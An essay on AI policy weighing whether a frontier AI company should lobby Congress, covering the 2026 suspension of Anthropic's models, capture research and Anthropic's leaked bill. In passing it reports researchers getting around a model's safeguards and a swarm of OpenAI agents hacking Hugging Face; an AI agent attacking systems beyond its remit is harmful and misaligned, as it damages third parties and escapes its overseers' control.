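A company that lobbies the government may also need its goodwill. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that officials unhappy with its views could open investigations, apply rules selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often warn about changes in regulation. But the government had already acted quickly against Anthropic.

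On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop providing either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

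Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, so cooperating early hadn't protected Anthropic.

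The Commerce Department had never used this power before, and export control experts doubted that it applied. People use these models through remote access, which the export rules don't cover. But a company whose best products are offline can't comfortably wait for a court to decide. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day instead.

The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials when it detected malicious use. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their research. It had trained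 a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests.

These may be useful safety measures, but the way the government got them is a problem. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Officials who can take a product off the market and put it back can also ask for other things, such as support for a weak bill or silence about a bad one. There is no public evidence that they did. But the letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment on protocols, standards and releases "without elaborating", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so outsiders can't be sure what Anthropic agreed to.

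Anthropic had another reason to please the administration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility could have hindered the share sale, since few investors want a company whose products the government may switch off. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic became more conciliatory but kept its main demand. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, but said this order didn't meet that standard. When the controls ended, Anthropic called the outcome constructive and offered to help write a voluntary standard, but it still asked for strong regulation that applied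 equally to every developer.

Anthropic kept asking for a power to block releases after being hurt by a crude version of one. That makes its support more credible than it was in early June. But the experience also gave the company a new selfish reason to want a law, because clear criteria and a right of appeal would protect it from another sudden order.

### Public and private positions

People who follow AI policy have alleged that companies, including Anthropic, oppose regulation more firmly in private than in public. The evidence about Anthropic is weak. In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, one critic cited unnamed contacts in Washington and Brussels, but they had declined his request to say on the record what Anthropic had said and at which meeting. Another person in the discussion had heard similar stories, but both could have heard them from the same few people.

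The same critic pointed out that Amodei and Jack Clark were openly arguing against strong regulation at the time. If the stories were true, the private position was a blunter version of the public one. The stories also predate Anthropic's request for binding tests, so we can't use them to judge whether the company means what it says now.

The best evidence of Anthropic's private lobbying in 2026 suggests that it sought a government blocking power in private as well as in public. According to the Politico report that Lansing cites, the bill Anthropic was quietly promoting in Congress in October would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthropic's public framework sounds broader, because it would let the government act against any "unacceptable" risk from the four dangers. The full text of the bill could show whether Anthropic had narrowed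 its request or Politico had picked out one clause.

The evidence about OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is much stronger, because journalists obtained the paper. But the company wrote about GPT-3 in 2022, while Altman spoke about more powerful models in 2023. A company can also have honest reasons to be franker in private, such as explaining a security flaw it doesn't want to publicise. Some private contact leaves no record. Amodei had dinner with President Trump before the White House summit in September, and they reportedly discussed AI regulation, but neither side has published what they said.

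### Tests an outsider can apply

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but several kinds of behaviour are easier to check.

A company can publish the exact wording it wants, as Anthropic did for SB 1047. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. A company could therefore endorse a bill in public, ask for a loophole in private, and still file an accurate report. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt about its October bill by publishing it.

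A company's support for a rule is better evidence of its motives when the rule would require more than the company already does. SB 53 required little that was new from Anthropic, so Anthropic's endorsement was weak evidence. A power to block releases could cost the company far more, as events in June showed. Because a rule can also raise rivals' costs, a company's support is most convincing when a clause would cost the company at least as much as it would cost its rivals.

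A company should describe the same risks and ask for the same rules whether it is talking to Congress, European officials, investors or its own trade association. OpenAI did this badly in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic does better, since it told investors that it would keep seeking rules that could slow its growth, although Mowshowitz thinks it sounded less worried about AI in the prospectus than it usually does.

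A leading AI company can support rules that would outlast its lead. A law that copies its current practices will suit it for as long as it stays ahead. The company gives up more if it accepts testers it doesn't choose and a regulator that can raise the standard without its consent. If the law preempts state rules, the company can also accept an end date for the preemption.

A company's position should also hold when its fortunes change. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic was still asking for binding rules in October. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that has fallen behind may welcome a law that slows the leader. It would be more convincing if Anthropic kept the same position for several years, both when ahead and when behind. OpenAI's support for licensing lasted at most two years, and Anthropic's support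 for a blocking power is only about six months old.

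## Can others supply what the companies bring?

If universities, nonprofits or the government can do the same work, it matters little if a careful company stays out of Washington. An AI developer brings technical skill, money, political influence and private information about its models. Outsiders already have plenty of the first three, but they have few ways to get the private information.

### What only the developer knows

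Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without its developer's help. Anyone can pay to test a model that is on sale, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, others can study it directly. In September 2025 CAISI, the government's testing centre, published an evaluation of models whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had made public. But such tests come after release, and only the developer knows what its unreleased models can do, what went wrong in training, and how often its safeguards fail in everyday use.

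People outside the companies can supply the general warning that AI could be dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, but Congress can still learn that many experts are concerned without hearing it from Anthropic.

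Outsiders also have the skill to investigate serious incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood could do this work only because OpenAI gave it access.

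A law could make that invitation unnecessary. Later that month, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Under such a law, an auditor could see a developer's private information even if the developer had no lobbyist.

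### What commenters tell federal agencies

In a November 2026 study of public comments on AI policy, Tran and colleagues tested whether companies supply agencies with more technical evidence than anyone else. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies announce proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 40 notices from ten agencies. Each notice was mainly about AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The notices had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped near-identical comments from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664 comments.

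A language model then extracted 26,540 citations from the comments, and the researchers sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. When they checked the model against comments they had labelled by hand, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that counts both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a regression that adjusted for comment length, as well as for differences between individual organisations and between the proposals.

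In the table, the last column multiplies each ratio by the four citations that the regression predicts for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
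| Business | (baseline) | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

The top four groups all cited significantly more than businesses did, though the differences among those four could be due to chance. The gap was widest for science, where universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

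The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other organisations in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health. Just 38 organisations made 55% of all the self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. About 40% of the research papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses, which contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses cited their own papers, 64% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, against 39% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

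Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the fear of capture through technical information. They also borrow two terms from Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow a decision-maker's choices, while an honest broker uses it to widen them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. The data don't justify these labels, because the researchers did not record which policies each comment asked for, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand.

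The study also can't show who influenced the agencies, because many of the proposals never led to a binding rule that could be compared with the comments. Older studies of other rules found that businesses had more influence than most commenters.

Citations also don't measure private knowledge. Suppose Anthropic told an agency that one of its safeguards had failed in 3% of internal tests. That might be the most useful sentence in any of the comments, but it would add nothing to the count because there would be no publication to cite. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put a technical report, and their business category covers companies of every kind. So the study gives good reason to think that universities and nonprofits can supply agencies with published evidence, but it provides very little basis for judging whether they could replace what a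 frontier developer knows.

### Government testers

A government with its own testers can check what companies say. The Commerce Department founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). By June it had done more than forty evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

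Since then the centre has become much less useful to anyone outside the executive branch. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It had not resumed publishing by November, when ABC News ran an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

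Some people think working closely with the White House could bring the centre more money and prominence. There is also good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help attackers. But if the centre publishes nothing, Congress and the public have to rely on what the companies choose to report. The administration had not published its voluntary testing framework either, weeks after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

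Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It was founded in 2023 and gives away its testing software. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Members of Congress can read whatever it publishes. But no British law requires a developer to hand over a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute early access to their models, months after promising it.

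Both bodies can test a released model without permission. They need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, to try a version with its safeguards removed, or to learn how the company trained it. A company could provide all of this without lobbying, so it could leave Washington and still give the testers access.

Staying out of policymaking might, however, deprive agencies such as CAISI of political support. In 2025 CAISI's predecessor seemed likely to lose many of its staff to Elon Musk's cuts to the federal workforce. It survived partly because of support from the technology industry, pushback from Congress and its staff's technical expertise, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A careful company that stops lobbying therefore stops defending the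 agency best able to manage without the company's help. But an agency that depends on developers for political support and for the models it tests may hesitate to publish a result that damages them.

### Who pays the outsiders

Nonprofits could do some of this testing instead, but most need donors. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Coefficient had given more than $580 million to AI safety around the time it changed its name, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

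Most of Coefficient's money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. The mix of donors is changing. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million of it came from other people. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. He also cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away about $37 billion.

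Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. If an audit finds something alarming and Anthropic's shares fall, the donors who pay for audits have less to give. A foundation can reduce this problem by selling its shares early and investing the money elsewhere. It is harder to remove the suspicion that grantees will go easy on the company that made their donors rich.

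In September 2026 two critics on the right took up that suspicion. Crozier reported on groups backed by Anthropic's allies, including the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. Tarbell had answered similar questions in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, where its director, Cillian Crosson, said that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Crosson and Berger were denying that donors give instructions. Donors could still choose people who already agree with them, although Tarbell says it doesn't select fellows by ideology.

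The other critic was the Foundation for Freedom Online. Its *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes the nonprofit METR as Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The foundation also objects to the politics of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. So replacing private donors with public money wouldn't satisfy every critic.

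Some safety groups are willing to attack Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, says that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting safety first.

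Public criticism is good evidence that the money hasn't stopped everyone in the field from speaking out. It is weaker evidence about the groups that say nothing, some of which may be hoping for a grant or a job. People move between the funders and the company. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), and disclosed that he had shown the essay to both organisations before publishing it. This openness helps readers judge possible conflicts of interest, but a funder's staff may still think differently about a company they might one day join.

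### Political weight

Outside groups can also bring political support that no AI company has. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that labour unions and a conservative think tank signed a shared declaration of AI priorities, as did figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Their support can't look like a bid for market share. But many of these allies don't share the safety movement's most extreme fears, so they may use their influence on jobs or children's safety and leave testing AI models for biological weapons risks to others. The companies' campaign money is replaceable too, since Public First Action raised most of its funds from donors other than Anthropic.

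Unlike a union, a frontier developer has had to run the tests itself, so it can credibly tell a senator that a testing rule is workable. OpenAI could now say this in Anthropic's place, but its positions have changed often enough that a bill's supporters might not want to depend on it.

### Disclosing facts without lobbying

A careful company could keep supplying the facts that only it has and otherwise stay out of policymaking. It would publish its test results, including the bad ones, give government testers early access to its models, and answer questions from any office that asked. It would not endorse bills, draft amendments or fund political groups.

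Anthropic's Jack Clark described the company in similar terms in January 2024, telling Axios that it wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who "generate information and pass it on". He said he was uneasy about how much more the company knew than lawmakers did. But in the same interview he asked for clearer copyright rules on training data, ample funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and a law giving people the right to know when they are talking to an AI. He also warned against trying to design "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" too early. An honest broker, as Pielke defines the term, would have set out several ways to regulate AI and explained what each would do. Clark instead recommended some policies and discouraged others, and at least one of these positions could help Anthropic's business.

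Anthropic has since moved much further from that role. In October 2026, a draft of its own federal bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Officials have more reason to check a company's evidence when it is promoting its own bill, even though promoting one is not dishonest.

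Giving up lobbying wouldn't remove all bias, since a company can still influence policy by choosing what to disclose and to whom. Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview more widely, it warned a group of outside experts and large companies about what the model could do. Tech Policy Press praised the warning but objected that the group included no labour union or AI accountability organisation. Anthropic reasonably started with companies that could fix the software flaws, but the people who heard first also had more time to shape the government's response.

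A company could limit this kind of bias by announcing which tests it will run before it knows the results, and then publishing all the results. It could post its briefings online so that a bill's opponents see the same material as its sponsors. Outside evaluators could check the underlying data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the government shouldn't accept claims about AI entirely on faith when it could ask for verifiable evidence.

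Questions about a particular bill would be harder to handle. If a senator asks whether a testing rule would work, the company can say which of its models the rule would cover, how long the tests take and what they cost, and leave the recommendation to others. Exaggerating the cost could defeat the bill as surely as openly opposing it, so the company would need to show the figures behind its estimate.

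Somebody else would have to use the facts to draft amendments and win votes for them, while rival companies kept lobbying with their own interpretation of the same evidence. Nonprofits can do much of that work, and they could do it better with facts they now lack. If Anthropic had published what its tests cost, a nonprofit could use those figures to respond to a trade association that called testing unaffordable, even if Anthropic had never endorsed the bill.

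## When is taking part better, and when is staying out better?

A company that only publishes its test results can neither weaken a bill nor rescue one. Simple arithmetic helps show which of these limits matters more.

### A decision rule

Let p0 be the chance that Congress passes a good law if the company stays out, and p1 the chance if it takes part. Let d be the share of the law's worth that the public loses because of the company's influence. If failure would leave things as they are, taking part is better when:

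p1 × (1 − d) > p0

Suppose the law is worth 100 to the public and d is 0.2, so the company's influence reduces the law's value to 80. The chances below come from the earlier contest formula and are still hypothetical. In the last column, failure means Congress passes a harmful law worth −50, such as one that cancels state rules without replacing them.

| Situation | Chance of the good law | Expected worth if failure changes nothing | Expected worth if failure brings a harmful law |
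|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | 24% | 24 | −14 |
| The company takes part | 39% | 31 | 1 |
| The company takes part and opponents respond | 30% | 24 | −11 |

If failure changes nothing, taking part is better unless opponents mobilise in response, which makes the two choices equal. If failure brings a harmful law, taking part is better even when opponents mobilise. Staying out then gives a 24% chance of gaining 100 and a 76% chance of losing 50, for an average of −14. The company's help is worth more in this case because each percentage point it adds to the chance of success also makes the harmful law less likely.

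The answer depends heavily on d, which measures how much the company weakens the law by taking part. If opponents don't respond, taking part is better until the company reduces the law's value by 38%, as before, or by nearly 60% if failure would be harmful. And d can be negative, since a developer that replaces an unworkable test with a good one improves the law.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book on capture, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the law still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. In the notation used here, capture is strong when d is greater than 1. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so they think abolishing a captured rule is seldom the right cure. But even weak capture can make staying out better. If d were 0.4, taking part would yield 23 and staying out 24, even though the weakened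 law would still be well worth having.

### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a law written without the company would be worth the full 100, but other companies would still be lobbying. In May 2026 an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill. Staff had presumably written most of its 269 pages before the trip, so the trip is better evidence of access than of influence. But if such access would reduce the law's worth by 30% when no careful company is there to object, staying out yields only 17.

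Taking part can also make a company lose trust that it will need later. In the example, taking part is ahead by only seven points before opponents respond, so a loss of trust worth eight points would make staying out better. After a draft of Anthropic's own bill leaked in October, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive". If legislators now discount its evidence as well as its bill, the loss of trust will also harm other laws.

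A law also affects what legislators can do next. Even a weak one might give an agency the staff and experience it could later use to ask for a stronger law. Or Congress might conclude that it has already dealt with AI.

A company estimating d will tend to put it too low, because it sees its own requests as improvements, and its critics may put it too high. When opponents respond, the choice between taking part and staying out changes at a d of about 0.2, and nobody can measure d well enough to tell 0.15 from 0.25. The rule is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

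### Which conditions favour which choice

| Condition | Taking part looks better if | Staying out looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative | Failure would bring a harmful law | Failure would change little, or a good law will probably pass anyway |
| Replaceability | Nobody else can do what the company does | Others would do it |
| Officials' expertise | Officials can check the company's claims | Officials would have to rely on the company's wording |
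| Cost to the company | The rule would cost it at least as much as its rivals | The rule mainly suits its business |
| Visibility | Outsiders are following the details | Only companies are |

A company has less reason to take part when a good law is already likely. Suppose the law has an 80% chance of passing without the company and 85% with it. Taking part is worthwhile only if the company's influence lowers the law's value by less than 6%. After the incidents of summer 2026, many more people were pressing Congress for AI rules than in 2024, so an argument for lobbying that was right in 2024 might no longer hold.

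Staying out can be better if other groups will step in, even when the alternative is a harmful law. In the earlier example, other groups stepped in when the company stayed out, and the law had a 32% chance of passing. If the alternative were a harmful law, staying out would yield −2, compared with −11 for taking part and provoking opponents.

Some evidence on officials' expertise comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and state legislators write model bills together. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used an internal ALEC list of 231 laws that states had based on its models in 1995. His statistical model predicted about 14 such laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most. Legislatures with little money and short sessions also enacted more of them. This made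 a big difference in conservative states, where legislators already liked ALEC's ideas, and little or none in liberal ones, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as help for allies would predict. The study covers one year and shows only a correlation, but Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, found a similar pattern over two decades.

A company's draft may therefore be most likely to become law where officials are least able to improve it. In the rule's terms, p1 and d rise together. The political scientist Lynda Powell, whom Hertel-Fernandez cites, argues that interest groups have more influence in well-resourced legislatures, because seats there are worth more and campaigns cost more. Powell and Hertel-Fernandez could both be right, about different methods of influence. Expert staff would make members of Congress rely less on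 a company's drafting but wouldn't reduce their interest in campaign money.

Visibility has a more consistent effect. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concludes from his research on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan that business has less power over an issue the more the public cares about it. The political scientist Mark Smith found something similar in the United States, according to the policy journal *American Affairs*. He examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a later set of papers, argues that an issue's visibility is socially constructed, not fixed. A company that worries about its own influence can therefore draw attention to what it is asking for.

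### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had been circulating its draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced a bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and would preempt state laws such as SB 53.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's version much weaker. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a developer could also pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking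 the model, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Suppose the draft is worth half as much as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could then justify promoting the draft only if it were at least twice as likely to pass. A milder bill might well have a better chance because fewer companies would oppose it, but twice the chance is a lot to expect.

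The draft partly fits the idea that a company's influence does the most damage where a rule would cost it the most. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on protecting models from theft, which suits Anthropic, and worse on blocking models, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. But Hashim also thought the draft was better on automated AI research, even though Anthropic's business plan depends on that research.

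He attributes the weak blocking power to how the government treated Anthropic, whose models it had forced offline in June. Anthropic's fear of the government isn't purely selfish. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system for AI, says that a powerful regulator could retaliate against developers that fall out of political favour. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against such retaliation, but providing one doesn't require letting evaluators certify themselves.

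Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas written as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators will treat such a draft as a starting point for bargaining. If he is right, a weak draft could lead to a weaker law even if Anthropic sincerely wants more.

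Within three days of publication, Cimino said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. The company might have fixed it anyway, but critics could press for the change only because the text was public.

### Four ways of taking part

Giving evidence is nearly always worthwhile, because officials want a developer's private information and can't easily get it elsewhere. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Evidence can still mislead. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who had worked to prevent cybercrime represented a crypto exchange. The former officials gave Congress expertise mixed with points that suited the company. Legislators can't easily tell the two apart during a hearing,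 so a company that testifies should also publish the data behind its claims.

The conditions matter much more with lobbying. The safest kind is opposing a harmful bill, because the company isn't writing new rules that it could bend in its favour, and defenders of existing law usually have the advantage. Anthropic lobbied this way against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban would probably have failed anyway.

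Publicly asking for a new law, such as mandatory testing, is riskier, and privately drafting its definitions for an office with one technology aide is riskier still. But private drafting is also where a knowledgeable company can help most. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the stage before a proposal exists was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. A company that wanted to limit its influence could let officials write the first draft and then comment on it publicly.

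The case for campaign funding is weaker. Other donors could have replaced at least part of Anthropic's gifts, and nobody can yet trace a change in federal policy to either side's spending. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) attributes corporate managers' influence mainly to their capacity to lobby and legislators' deference to them, not to campaign donations. Donations also make a company's evidence look less neutral.

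The best argument for funding campaigns is that legislators may refuse to sponsor safety bills if a hostile super PAC threatens them and nobody offers to help. Donors with no AI product to sell could provide that help and would arouse less suspicion, so a company has a good reason to fund campaigns only if there are too few such donors.

Voluntary pacts can do some good while Congress is deadlocked, but they can also make a law less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants became less inclined to seek strict regulation when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest environmental programmes, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined.

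If AI works the same way, a careful company has the most leverage when it is the only one still refusing to join. Anthropic could have refused to sign the White House Accord in September 2026 and carried out the promised audits anyway. The public would have lost little, and the accord might have looked less like a substitute for a law. But the experiments were about environmental policy, and Congress may respond differently to an AI pact.

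If a voluntary pact would do a tenth as much good as a law, signing it is a mistake when it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than about ten percentage points. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of ways to govern AI models in use, suggests that many pacts do little good. It concludes that voluntary commitments formalise what the leading companies already do and bind only the companies that sign. Some technical checks also need a trusted outside body to verify the results, and the industry can't supply one by itself. A careful company should therefore ask what a pact would add to current practice before signing, and should keep asking for the law if it does sign.

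### Safeguards

Safeguards can reduce the harm from a company's influence. If they cut d from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first example, taking part would yield 27 instead of 24 after opponents respond, which would break the tie.

Publishing lobbying positions is the easiest safeguard, and a company can do it without waiting for a law. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, but a list of meetings doesn't show what a company asked for. The reaction to Anthropic's draft suggests publishing the requested wording would help more. It would work best on bills that already attract attention. Several advocacy groups had experts ready to read Anthropic's draft over a weekend, but an amendment to an obscure bill might get no readers.

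Limits on moves between government and industry are harder to design. An interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That may be a coincidence, and the experts disagreed about how serious a problem such moves are. But one expected the people who wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand, and another said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge conflicts of interest.

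A long ban on former officials working for AI companies would discourage engineers from working at government testing centres, which already struggle to keep them. It makes more sense to let former officials take technical jobs at these companies but stop them from lobbying their old colleagues, since clients pay lobbyists for those personal connections. Federal law already restricts such lobbying by many senior officials and congressional staff, usually for a year or two, and Congress could lengthen the period for people who write AI rules.

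Money for independent experts would probably help most. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who compared three public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of the industries they oversaw and had built up their own scientific expertise. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, argues that agencies in complex fields need to offer careers that depend less on the industry. Splitting oversight between several agencies, a common proposal for preventing capture, could backfire in AI by spreading the few available experts even more thinly.

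It also matters who pays for technical expertise in government. Companies have helped to pay for technical staff in Congress, and a former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This is an improvement if those forms are unworkable, but it may be a quiet form of capture if they are only expensive for the industry. It would be hard to tell which while companies were paying the salaries. Public funding would remove that doubt. It would also reduce the harm of staying out, because officials would need the companies less. A careful company that lobbied only for CAISI's budget would help to reduce that need.

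Review dates can help when a law gets something wrong. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also writing in Moss and Carpenter's book, argue that companies have to spend much more to capture a rule if officials keep re-examining it. But an expiry date protects the public only if it applies to the right part of the law. The June draft that Roll Call reported on would have returned states' powers after three years even if Congress did nothing. If the duty to test models had expired instead, opponents could have ended it by stalling.

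A better law would end preemption automatically, keep the safety duties in force, and let an agency raise the standards in the meantime. Anthropic's leaked draft didn't give the Commerce Department that power, so if the draft had become law and preempted the state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.
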